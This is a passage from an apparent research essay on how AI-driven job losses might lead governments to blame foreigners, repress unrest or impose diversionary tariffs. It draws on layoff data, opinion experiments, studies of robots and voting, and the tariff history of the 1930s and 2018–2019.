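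An employer's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of the real one, because "we are reorganizing around AI" pleases investors more than "we hired too many people." The monthly numbers also depend on a few large companies. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. Much of November's jump may therefore come from one company's plan for the next four years. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower through November than in the same months of 2025.

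But consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI for job cuts, as were technology companies, according to Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers' 5,711 cuts were their highest monthly total on record, slightly above November 2008, during the financial crisis.

Workers report far more job losses from AI than employers do. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Among some 160 million American workers, that would be nearly 5 million people, more than twenty times the number in employers' announcements. The survey's random error is about one percentage point, too little to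 explain the gap. Small companies rarely announce layoffs, and some workers probably blame AI for jobs they lost for other reasons. In the same survey, about 9% of workers credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, and 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI.

### Forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The evidence from American graduates does not fit a steady loss of those jobs, which would have reached about 15% by December 2026. But Amodei did not predict a steady pace, and AI systems have improved a lot since his forecast. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, warned in 2026 that the year's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu quote that warning, but their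 own figures for the summer show that it did not come true. They also quote Bill Gates, who warned more loosely in 2026 of fewer entry-level openings for young people.

These are executives' guesses, and none of them has a method others could check. Companies' plans are a better guide to the next few years, and Procter & Gamble's would remove jobs gradually until 2030. A country can absorb the loss of 20% of one company's supply-chain jobs over four years, but it would have much more trouble if most large employers made similar cuts at the same time.

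### Two countries with the same unemployment

Two hypothetical countries each start with 5% unemployment and an output of 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners receive 40. Unemployment then rises to 10% in both. In one country, a recession cuts output by 4%, roughly as happened in the United States between late 2007 and mid-2009. In the other, companies replace staff with AI and output rises by 4%.

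For simplicity, assume that people who keep their jobs earn the same as before, that the government taxes wages at 30% and owners' income at 20%, and that benefits replace half of a lost wage. In both countries, employment falls from 95% of the labor force to 90%, so total wages fall from 60 to 56.8 (60 × 90/95).

| | Before | Recession | AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 96 | 104 |
| Unemployment | 5% | 10% | 10% |
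| Wages | 60 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 39.2 | 47.2 |
| Tax revenue | 26 | 24.9 | 26.5 |
| Extra unemployment benefits | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Change in the government's budget | 0 | −2.7 | −1.1 |

In the AI boom, the government has more tax revenue than before. It could replace all 3.2 of the lost wages by taxing the owners' gain of 7.2, and the owners would still be 4 better off. In the recession, there is no gain to tax. The owners have already lost 0.8, and replacing the wages would take another 3.2 from them.

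The AI country's advantage depends on its government being able to tax the profits. If it collected less than about 13% of the owners' extra income, its revenue would fall even though output had grown. Revenue would also fall at the 20% rate if half of the gain went to companies the government couldn't tax. That is a real possibility for the many countries that will buy their AI from American or Chinese companies.

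Public anger would probably also differ, even with the same number of people out of work. In a recession, most people know a business that is failing and many fear for their own jobs, but they also expect a recovery. In the AI boom, the nine in ten who still have jobs may be doing well, which makes the unemployed easier to ignore at an election. But the unemployed can see that somebody got richer from their loss, and they have no recovery to wait for. Fear could also spread to workers who expect the next version of the software to do their jobs.

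In a recession, the leader has little money to spend, but there is a fair chance that the economy will recover by itself. A foreign quarrel that distracts voters for a few months could be enough to reach the recovery. If AI has permanently eliminated jobs, a few months' distraction helps the leader very little. The government can afford to compensate people, but it must take the money from companies and shareholders who fund campaigns and can threaten to move abroad. A leader who will not tax them is in much the same position as one who has no money, and might find a foreign quarrel just as tempting. The weak step in the argument for diversion is therefore the claim that owners are powerful enough to prevent compensation, rather than the claim that the government lacks money.

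The first responses to weak job markets in 2026 were domestic. After the November figures, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua that Democrats, who are about to take control of Congress, would probably propose job incentives and expand training. In July, China published a five-year plan to help 25 million unemployed urban workers find new jobs. But both governments faced mild problems, and ten percent unemployment would put them under much more pressure.

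### Which findings on downturns carry over

Findings based on economic growth apply poorly to a country where AI cuts jobs while output rises. Zeigler and colleagues found that recessions made leaders who could run again more likely to start disputes, but this country is not in a recession. By the measure used in the 2024 study of slowing growth, its economy is speeding up, which would predict fewer conflicts. That prediction would be right only if leaders respond to output. If they respond to voters' anger about jobs, the danger remains but does not show up in the growth figures.

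Explanations that depend on a shortage of money or shared wealth apply less to the AI country. Oakes expected poor states to be more prone to diversionary war because they cannot afford relief. In the laboratory game, players fought more when the pot was shrinking, but the AI country's wealth is growing. One reason for restraint is also weaker. China made concessions to its neighbors after the Great Leap Forward, and after 1989 it needed foreign capital and markets. A government with a booming economy has less need of its neighbors' goodwill, and might behave more like the governments that became more hostile when their export prices rose.

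Findings about political anger apply best to job losses from AI because they do not depend on what happens to output. Losing a football match angers the public without making the country poorer, and Amarasinghe found that governments responded to such losses mainly with hostile words. Morgan and Bickers found that American presidents used force when they lost support within their own party. Ayers and colleagues linked Russian escalation in Donbas to protests, not to the state of the economy. These results suggest that a government facing organized anger over AI job losses would respond with more hostile rhetoric or by escalating an existing conflict, and would respond most strongly to anger among its own supporters.

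### Who loses, how fast, and for how long

Recessions usually hit construction, manufacturing and people without degrees hardest. Generative AI is best at writing, programming and paperwork, so it threatens graduates, office staff and entry-level workers first. These workers vote more than average, live mostly in cities and know how to organize. American graduates now lean toward the Democrats. If Morgan and Bickers are right that presidents respond to falling support within their own party, heavy job losses among graduates would put more pressure on a Democratic president than on a Republican one.

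The speed of job losses matters because voters notice sudden changes more than gradual ones. If 10% of the staff in an occupation leave each year and companies replace none of them, employment falls by a tenth in a year without a single layoff, and the people who would have been hired do not know which jobs they lost. Bergeaud and colleagues describe roughly this pattern in France. It would produce weaker protest than mass layoffs and give governments time to respond. A sudden wave of layoffs, such as one set off by competitors copying each other's cuts, would produce stronger protest and leave governments less time.

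Many job losses in a recession are temporary. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and was back to 5% six years later, though many people who had lost steady jobs went on earning less than they would have otherwise. AI may permanently shrink some occupations. Workers in them can retrain, so their unemployment need not be permanent, but a forty-five-year-old claims adjuster has fewer years to recover the cost of retraining than a twenty-three-year-old does. Unemployment will be permanent for most workers only if AI learns new tasks faster than people can move into them, and nobody knows yet whether it will.

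### Unrest at home

Some writers expect AI job loss to lead to violence within countries rather than between them. Peter Turchin, who studies recurring periods of instability in history, has the most developed version of this argument. He starts with how much social power the displaced group has. Cars and tractors reduced the number of horses in America from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, with no political effect because horses have no political power. Men without degrees lost ground from the 1970s onward and had little power to stop it, so they turned to populist politicians. In his view, revolutions need leaders and organization, which discontented members of the elite provide, and AI now threatens the people who become those leaders.

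Turchin worries most about lawyers, the profession of Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new lawyers earn around $190,000 and about half earn around $60,000, and many have more than $160,000 of debt. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. He says that societies which produced such a surplus usually ended in revolution, civil war or both. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal similarly warned about what could follow a collapse in elite employment.

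Political scientists have long known that educated people without suitable work can be dangerous to a government. Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, quotes Samuel Huntington's line that "alienated university graduates prepare revolutions", and accepts that a large gap between graduates' expectations and their jobs has destabilized countries such as India in the 1970s and Egypt in the 2000s. Mounk doubts that the United States is in that position, and the 2026 data support this doubt, since unemployment among American graduates has not risen significantly.

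A reader of the post raised two objections to Turchin's forecast. The first was that America has no large generation of young adults to join mass protests. Turchin agreed that the number of people in the most volatile age group is falling, but replied that other drivers of instability matter more. The second was that unemployed lawyers have no revolutionary ideology. The reader cited Jack Goldstone, whose theory Turchin builds on and who later said he had understated how early ideology matters in revolutions. This seems the stronger objection, although an ideology that blames the owners of the machines for lost jobs would not be hard to construct. Automating 44% of legal tasks also would not necessarily eliminate 44% of lawyers' jobs, since cheaper legal work can increase the demand for it.

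*The Fourth Industrial Revolution, Artificial Intelligence, and Domestic Conflict* (Hunter, Albert and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar concern. It combines earlier research with interviews of ten AI experts from think tanks, universities, technology companies, the military and cybersecurity, and discusses how governments could reduce the risk of civil conflict and domestic terrorism. Ten interviews can show that the concern is reasonable, but not how likely conflict is, and AI experts have no special knowledge of civil wars.

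American security agencies are already preparing for such unrest. In May 2026 WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centers. In one report, quoted by Gizmodo, New York's counterterrorism bureau warned that upheaval caused by AI could set off big protests within about five years that turn into riots and extremist attacks, especially in large cities. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* lists job displacement and the spread of data centers among the sources of public anger. A week later, *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reported on a police document showing that officers searched social media for posts opposing AI data centers.

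The documents show that some officials regard critics of AI as a policing problem, which makes repression a more likely first response than a foreign conflict. They do not prove that violence is coming. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) classes the potential extremism as a hazard, meaning that no harm has happened yet, and it is the job of security agencies to imagine possible threats.

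Unrest at home is probably the more immediate danger, since protest needs only angry people, while diversionary conflict also needs a leader who directs that anger abroad. But both can happen at once, as when the Russian government repressed protesters while escalating in Donbas. A government facing the unemployed lawyers Turchin describes could do the same if it could persuade enough people that foreigners were to blame.

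## Whom people blame when machines take jobs

Suppose an insurance company in an American town cuts 340 jobs. Software replaces 300 claims handlers, and the company moves the other 40 jobs to an office in Manila. The local paper prints a photograph of the new office, and a year later most people in the town believe that the jobs went to the Philippines. This is misattribution, since nobody set out to deceive anyone. Then a Senate candidate who has seen the company's figures tells a rally there that foreigners took the town's jobs. This is scapegoating, because the candidate knows that software replaced most of the workers.

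The town's mistake made the candidate's job easy. If people had blamed the software, the candidate would have had to change their minds first, and an opponent could have won applause by proposing to tax the software company. The 40 real jobs in Manila also make the claim hard to rebut, because anyone who mentions the other 300 seems to be defending the insurer. Better information might correct the town's honest mistake, but it would not stop a candidate who already has it.

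### What Americans believed about factory jobs

Americans have made a similar mistake about manufacturing. Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, found that as of 2018 public discussion blamed the loss of factory jobs mainly on trade. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, cite an estimate that competition from China explains about 10% of the manufacturing jobs lost in the 2000s, or at most nearly 20% if indirect effects are included. They say that technology and changes in domestic demand matter much more. Yet in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

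The same survey offers a rough test of whether people threatened by machines turn against foreigners. Workers described their jobs, so 2,652 of them can be matched with Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of how likely computers are to take over each occupation. Among workers with similar education, income and party loyalty, those at higher risk were more likely to oppose new free trade agreements and to want less immigration. The pattern held even among people whose jobs face almost no competition from imports, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers.

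That fits misattribution but doesn't prove it. A waiter may oppose trade because his brother lost a factory job to imports. The survey also compared different people at one point in time instead of following people who lost their jobs to machines. Workers whose jobs computers had already changed were, if anything, more supportive of trade. They had kept their jobs, and some had probably gained from the change.

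Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether learning about automation makes people less hostile to trade. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), making people more aware of automation at work did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for preparing workers for new technology. The belief that trade is to blame for job losses may be hard to shift, or the opposition may have other sources, such as nationalism. Either way, an information campaign probably wouldn't do much to protect a country from a leader who wants to blame foreigners.

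### A plant closes, for six different reasons

Di Tella and Rodrik ran the most informative experiment on how the cause of a layoff changes what people want done about it. In 2018 they recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 5,685 after removing those who had rushed or admitted to not paying attention. Most read an invented news story about a garment plant about to close, with 900 jobs at risk. The stories differed only in the reason for the closure. A control group read about the same plant with no job losses. Everyone then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict clothing imports.

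| Reason given for the closure | Share choosing import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 10% |
| Mistakes by management | 12% |
| Automation and other new technology | 16% |
| Lower demand for the product | 17% |
| Production moving to France | 25% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 31% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with a mention of labor abuses | 30% |

Even a story that blamed the closure on machines raised support for import restrictions by about six points. A story that said the work had moved to Cambodia raised it by about 21 points. People are much less eager to punish foreigners when they know a machine is responsible than when they think the work went abroad. A politician therefore has a lot to gain by persuading them that foreigners took the jobs.

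Limiting respondents to three choices probably exaggerated the six-point effect. They could not choose to tax the machines, slow their introduction or make the company pay, so anyone who wanted to do more than hand out benefits could only choose import restrictions. A real debate about AI would include those other options.

The story that blamed management was the only version that clearly raised support for financial help, and it barely changed support for import restrictions. Import restrictions help the company as well as its workers, and Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward managers who had failed. If voters come to blame their bosses for AI layoffs, they will probably ask for compensation before trade barriers.

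Answers varied with politics and education. Among firm supporters of Hillary Clinton, who lost the 2016 presidential election, the automation story had almost no effect on support for import restrictions (8%, compared with 7% in the control group). Among firm supporters of Donald Trump, it raised support from 17% to 25%, and the Cambodia story raised it to 56%. Stories about trade raised support by roughly 20 points among people without postgraduate degrees, but by only about 8 among people with them, an increase that could be due to chance. Generative AI threatens graduates and office staff first, so many of the people it displaces may be harder to turn against imports than garment workers were.

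Mutz's experiments come closer to measuring hostility. She varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation, and this changed how much they supported international trade, how upset they were about the losses, and whether they believed tariffs could bring the jobs back. Among white Americans, the loss of even one job to trade strengthened the feeling that their nation was superior to others. A leader seeking conflict with another country could use that feeling, though it is far from support for conflict.

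Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that voters react differently to automation and offshoring because they care about which groups gain from a change as well as who loses. Unlike automation, moving a factory abroad benefits an identifiable group of outsiders. If so, people can be angry about losing jobs to machines without turning on another country, unless someone can point to foreigners who profit from the machines.

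Immigrants are a closer target. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) describes an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in which people had to propose layoffs at a company. They proposed laying off more immigrants when the company was installing labor-saving machines than when it was merely restructuring, though nobody had told them that immigrants were to blame. They seem to have felt that when work becomes scarce, natives should have first claim to the remaining jobs. People can believe this even if they know that machines caused the losses.

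### Robots and votes for nationalist parties

Survey answers cost nothing, but votes decide who governs. Anelli and colleagues studied elections in fourteen Western European countries between 1993 and 2016, a period when companies there installed large numbers of industrial robots. A simple comparison of places with many robots and places with few would mislead, because the two kinds of place differ in other ways. They therefore measured how exposed each region was from the industries it already had before the robots came:

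$$\text{exposure} = \sum_{j} (\text{region's starting share of workers in industry } j) \times (\text{new robots per worker in industry } j)$$

Suppose carmakers across a country add 50 robots for every 1,000 car workers, and other industries add none. A region where 20% of workers make cars has an exposure of 10 robots per 1,000 workers, and one where 2% do has an exposure of 1. Neither figure depends on what local managers or voters do later.

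German carmakers might have bought robots because of something in Germany, such as a boom, that also changed how Germans voted. To address this, Anelli and colleagues used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption in each country, and kept only the predicted part. A boom in Germany should not make French factories buy robots. The method would still fail if the industries that bought the most robots were also hurt by something else in every country at the same time, and competition from China is the obvious candidate.

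They also calculated each person's exposure from their age, gender and education and the jobs that similar people in the region used to have. This measure includes, for example, a young man who delivers parcels but would once have worked in a car plant. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), a later article by the same three researchers, found that more exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for globalization and hostility to immigrants.

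The effect was large. According to Bocconi University in Milan, where the three work, radical-right voting differed by 3.5 percentage points between people at the 25th and the 75th percentile of exposure. Average support was only about 5%. If the two groups were equally far from that average, support would be roughly 3.3% in the less exposed group and 6.8% in the more exposed one. In northern France in 2002, the gap between high and low exposure reached 6.5 points.

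*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that support for Trump in 2016 was higher in parts of the United States with more exposure to robots. It estimated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if that exposure had not grown in the years just before the election. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so even a small effect of robots would have been enough to change the result.

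None of this shows that the voters blamed foreigners. Radical-right parties promise many kinds of protection, and Anelli and colleagues note that some have proposed taxes on companies that use robots. Some voters might also have chosen these parties because they were fed up with the established ones. Left-wing parties, which promised compensation, gained nothing. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer found those promises credible, and that automation had weakened the unions that used to tie factory workers to the left. Still, people who vote for nationalist parties can bring them to power whatever their reasons, as happened in Germany during the Depression.

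By one estimate, the spread of robots over eight years also cut turnout in American presidential elections by about a million voters, while rising imports from China had no such effect. If losing work to AI discourages people from voting in the same way, leaders would have less reason to appease or distract them.

### Why AI may be different

Politicians rarely attacked robots by name, or other countries for building them. Most of the industrial robots in American factories came from Japanese and European companies such as Fanuc, ABB and Kuka. A politician could have told auto workers, with some truth, that Japanese machines had taken their jobs, but Trump and others complained about Japanese cars instead. Foreign-made technology doesn't automatically lead people to blame foreigners, perhaps because they see a robot as something their employer bought.

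The people and companies behind AI are well known. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, many can name the head of the company that makes it, and executives such as Dario Amodei have predicted that AI will eliminate jobs. Employers now cite AI in layoff announcements. Translators and programmers displaced by AI have a much clearer target for blame than welders displaced by robots had. Because the best-known AI companies are American, this should make Americans less likely to blame foreigners for job losses, but it could make people elsewhere more likely to.

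Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, showed 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios in which either generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad) changed jobs and prices. They varied the details at random to measure how much each one mattered. Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most strongly, and cared about prices at least as much as about jobs. So a country could lose many jobs to AI without a backlash if the people who kept theirs enjoyed cheaper services, and a politician who wanted a backlash would do better to blame foreign workers than AI.

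In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro says respondents who expect AI to complement workers lean toward retraining and social insurance, while those who expect it to replace workers lean toward robot taxes and limits on immigration. Immigration limits don't stop software from replacing workers, so this looks like misattribution again. But someone who expects fewer jobs might reasonably want fewer people competing for them, and the group that expects replacement is also more conservative to begin with. Across both countries and all parties, the most popular response was retraining, followed by more regulation and then a stronger safety net.

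Politicians might also struggle to mobilize people over AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Among those who had read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. Other respondents first read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. But reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, and overall the statements made people less likely to mobilize and reduced support for the more extreme petitions.

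Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have not taken up AI as an issue. The experiment is a weak guide to scapegoating, though. Its pessimistic statement warned about jobs and working conditions and promised to protect workers, but it did not attack a foreign country, and accusing someone can have quite a different effect. The experiment also took place before employers began to cite AI for large layoffs.

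### Opinion and the campaign in 2026

Pollsters in 2026 have asked much more often whether people fear AI than whom they hold responsible for it. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll in June that covered rich countries such as the United States and Japan and emerging ones such as India and Nigeria. The most common fears included job losses, loss of human control over advanced systems and misuse by bad actors. People who fear for their jobs may blame their employer, the software company, the government or nobody.

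In the United States, opinion on AI has begun to follow party lines. In July, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) described a study of American and Canadian opinion by the group that had compared AI with offshoring. People's beliefs about how AI will affect the economy tended to match their politics, and the findings suggest that politicians could easily exploit the split. Neither party needs to blame China for layoffs if Democrats can blame Republicans for letting AI companies do as they please and Republicans can blame Democrats for holding them back.

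Heavy spending on the midterm campaign also made AI companies an easy domestic target for any candidate who wanted to run against them. Anthropic backed a group called Public First Action, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors at Andreessen Horowitz backed a rival called Leading the Future. The two groups mainly fought over how strictly governments in the United States should regulate AI.

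Clear cases of politicians blaming a foreign country for jobs lost to AI are hard to find. American critics of AI layoffs have mostly criticized companies. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, released a report that blamed rich technology owners and called for a tax on robots. A month later Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill that would make companies report the jobs they cut because of AI. China comes up in these debates mostly as a reason to build AI faster. A president who says the country cannot slow down because of China could easily go on to blame China for the lost jobs, but that argument does not seem to have become common.

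Foreign workers have drawn more blame than foreign governments. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which let companies bring in skilled workers, many of them programmers. He justified it partly by pointing to high unemployment among recent computer science graduates. Economists still disagree about how much of that unemployment AI has caused, but Trump blamed the visas. Whether that was scapegoating depends on what he believed, and he had opposed the visas long before ChatGPT existed, so the fee is a poor example of diversion. But it shows that a government can respond to unemployment in an occupation threatened by AI by acting against foreigners. About 70% of the visas go to Indians, and India's government complained about the harm to families.

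### Countries with good reason to blame foreigners

So far, the foreigners blamed for job losses to machines have had little or no responsibility for them. In India and the Philippines, blaming foreigners may be more accurate. India's technology services companies employ more than five million people, and call centers and back offices in the Philippines employ nearly two million. Much of their work is for American and other foreign clients, and much of it involves answering customers, writing routine code and processing documents, which generative AI does well. The companies that build that AI are mostly American or Chinese.

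An invented example shows why the grievance would be real. An American bank pays a Manila call center $12 million a year for the work of 1,000 people. It ends the contract and buys an AI service from a California company for $4 million a year. The bank saves $8 million, and the Philippines loses $12 million in export earnings. When an American insurer replaces American staff, the US government can tax the companies that gain and compensate the workers who lose their jobs. The Philippine government can tax neither the bank nor the AI company in this example, so it has 1,000 people to support and less money to support them.

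A Filipino politician who says that American companies and software took these jobs is right, and is not scapegoating. If the government then taxes foreign AI services or demands that AI companies pay for retraining, it is addressing the cause, and it might do so even if its hold on power were secure. Diversion is therefore harder to spot from outside when the blame is accurate, because the government can always point to the real grievance.

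Such governments also have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the United States. The Philippines relies on its defense treaty with the United States in its disputes with China, and India's outsourcing companies still need American clients for whatever work remains. Fravel's account of China after 1989 suggests that a government in this position would try to keep its customers happy. Haynes, and Crisher and Souva, found that troubled governments tend to target stronger states, but they studied political and military confrontation, and a country whose income depends on another's contracts has more to lose than most. People can also blame companies at home, because Indian companies are adopting AI themselves. When Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of them, announced about 12,000 job cuts in 2025, its chief executive denied that AI was the reason, and much of the criticism fell on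 the company.

The risk is greater where the AI comes from a country that is already a rival. In June 2020, two weeks after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on their disputed border, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. The government cited security and did not mention jobs. If Indian programmers lost their work to a Chinese AI system, an Indian government that needed a distraction could truthfully blame a country that many Indians already distrust, and it could use a ban again. The border dispute is also already under way, as the war in Donbas was when Moscow escalated it.

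The complaint would be much weaker in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI safety cooperation, because workers there who lose jobs to AI mostly lose them to their own country's AI. A Chinese leader could fairly say that American limits on chip exports have hurt Chinese technology companies, but those limits slow the spread of AI in China and so probably save some jobs there. An American president could blame China for AI layoffs with some justification only if American companies replaced staff with Chinese models, which is possible because several Chinese companies let anyone download their models for free. Otherwise, either leader would have to persuade people to blame the other country instead of a company at home whose name they already know.

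## Tariffs as a response to job losses

Tariffs may be the most likely form of diversion. A leader who has convinced voters that foreigners took their jobs has to act on that claim, and a tariff is the obvious choice because a president can announce one quickly without putting soldiers in danger.

### Cheaper than force, and easier to undo

Frieden (2026), in *The Cost of Geoeconomic Coercion*, notes that tariffs and sanctions can achieve political aims without the human and economic losses of war, though they can be expensive for the country that imposes them. A leader who wants popularity may care more about how visible that expense is than how large it is. York and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, estimate that the new American tariffs will cost the average household $840 in 2026, spread over hundreds of purchases. Voters can still notice the expense, and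 according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026), the 2025 tariffs contributed to inflation that angered voters before the midterm elections.

A president can also change a tariff quickly. York and Durante count more than 50 changes to American tariff policy since January 2025. However, removing a tariff is harder politically than legally. Joe Biden criticized the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 as a candidate but kept most of them as president, partly because dropping them without concessions from China would have looked weak.

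Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, provide the best evidence that governments now prefer economic hostility to military hostility. They used the same kind of news database as Amarasinghe, but corrected it against a human-checked one because computers often mistake routine dealings for hostile ones. They then divided each country pair's monthly hostility into four categories: fighting, military posture, trade and sanctions, and ordinary diplomacy. Over the past decade, the trade and sanctions share nearly doubled. Hostility between the United States and China was overwhelmingly economic, while Russia's relationship with Ukraine became militarized long before the 2022 invasion.

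Aizenman and colleagues describe this as governments substituting economic coercion for military confrontation, but their data support a slightly weaker claim. The study weights each pair of countries by how much they trade, so the United States and China affect the result far more than two poor neighbors do. Trade hostility's share can also double without any drop in military hostility. The study does not measure motives, so it cannot show how much of the economic hostility was diversionary.

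The same study found that hostile diplomacy had no effect on trade, but that trade hostility and fighting both reduced it substantially, with retaliation adding to the losses over several months. Amarasinghe's football study found that the targets of hostile words did not respond. A tariff is a bigger step than a speech because the other country is likely to retaliate. Econbrowser's *Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui* (2026), a blog post about the paper, highlights another finding that, through 2023, democracies were more constrained than other governments in using military force to coerce others. That makes tariffs an especially likely choice for an elected leader.

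### Telling a diversionary tariff from other tariffs

Most tariffs have nothing to do with diversion. A government may impose one because an industry lobbied for protection from its competitors, or because it wants revenue, a secure source of military supplies, or a bargaining chip in negotiations. Outside observers cannot see the motive, but they can see when a government imposes a tariff, which country it targets, and whether the protected industries are in places that lost jobs.

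| Motive | Timing | Target | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | After job losses or a fall in the leader's support, and usually before a vote | A country that voters already blame or dislike | Places that lost jobs, especially if the leader needs their votes |
| Lobbying | When an industry gains the ear of lawmakers | All foreign competitors | Well-organized industries, whether or not they are shrinking |
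| Bargaining | Before or during talks, with cuts after a deal | A country from which the government wants something | Whatever competes with the other country's main exports |
| Security | After a rival threatens supplies or gains military strength | Rivals, with exemptions for allies | Goods with military uses |
| Revenue | When the government needs money | Everybody | Whatever competes with the largest imports |

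The test is worst at telling diversion apart from sincere protectionism. Ministers who believe that imports destroyed the jobs would impose tariffs at the same time as a leader seeking a distraction, against the same country and to protect the same towns. The best clue is whether the leader wanted the tariff before the trouble began, since a tariff is diversionary only if the leader would have done less without a need to distract the public.

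### Smoot-Hawley and the 1930s

*The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009) shows that the Smoot-Hawley tariff, which President Herbert Hoover signed in June 1930, was not a panicked response to the Depression, though people often remember it as one. A House committee set the basic structure of the rates in early 1929, well before the economy began to shrink. The finished law raised the average tariff on dutiable imports from 40% to 47%.

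*The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2021) traces the Smoot-Hawley tariff to the 1920s, when American farmers who had borrowed heavily during the First World War lost income as European farms recovered. The Republicans promised them higher tariffs in the 1928 election. Congress then raised tariffs on many industrial goods too, and senators traded votes on individual rates, which many people denounced at the time. The timing, the lack of a particular foreign target and the vote trading all suggest lobbying. The promise itself was more like diversion, because farmers who depended on exports could gain nothing from a tariff on imported food.

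From 1931, protectionism spread through the rest of the world in response to the slump, and some governments went much further than others. Eichengreen and Irwin attribute the difference to the gold standard, under which a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. To keep that promise, a central bank had to keep interest rates high enough to stop gold from leaving the country, so it could not cut them to fight unemployment. Most governments also believed in balancing the budget, which ruled out large public spending. That left a country on gold to let wages and prices fall, restrict imports, or leave the gold standard.

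Britain left the gold standard in September 1931. The pound fell, British exports became cheaper, and gold began to flow to Britain from countries still on the standard. In September and October alone, twelve countries, including Uruguay and Denmark, imposed controls on foreign exchange. Countries that stayed on the gold standard later used tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls more than those that left, because they had few other ways to support employment at home.

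When AI causes job losses, a central bank can cut interest rates, but cheaper credit will not restore the job of a claims handler whose work a program now does. The US government might also lack other tools, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and President Trump will need their votes for any large program of benefits or retraining. He can impose many tariffs without them, under powers that earlier Congresses gave to the president. Tariffs may then appeal mainly because they are the one response that a president can carry out alone.

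Other countries retaliated against Smoot-Hawley. Using quarterly trade figures for 99 countries, Mitchener and colleagues found in their study's published 2022 version that American exports to countries that retaliated fell by 28% to 32%. In the 2021 version, they found that exports also fell by 15% to 22% to countries that had only protested officially. Many countries had signed agreements that forbade them to single out the United States, so they raised tariffs on goods that were especially important to it, such as cars. Canada raised its tariff on eggs from 3 to 10 cents a dozen, and American egg exports to Canada fell from 919,543 dozen to 13,662 dozen, according to the Cato Institute's review of a book by Douglas Irwin. Neither a country's trade balance with the United States nor the share of its exports that went there predicted whether it would respond, which suggests that a leader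 starting a trade quarrel cannot easily foresee which countries will respond.

Retaliation accounted for little of the protectionism of the 1930s. Relatively few countries raised their tariffs in late 1930 and early 1931, and Eichengreen and Irwin blame the wave of protectionism that followed on the European financial crisis of summer 1931. Irwin argues in his book that the Depression would have led many governments to raise trade barriers even without Smoot-Hawley.

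### The trade war of 2018 and 2019

Between 2018 and 2019 the first Trump administration raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%, and China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8.0% to 21.8%. The administration said it wanted to bring back manufacturing. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) studied whether the tariffs brought back jobs and whether they won votes.

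They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, and calculated how much protection each one received. A zone full of furniture factories scores high if the United States had bought a lot of its furniture from China and then put a high tariff on it. They did the same for foreign retaliation, and also accounted for the more than $23 billion that the government paid farmers in compensation. Then they compared what happened in zones with high and low scores.

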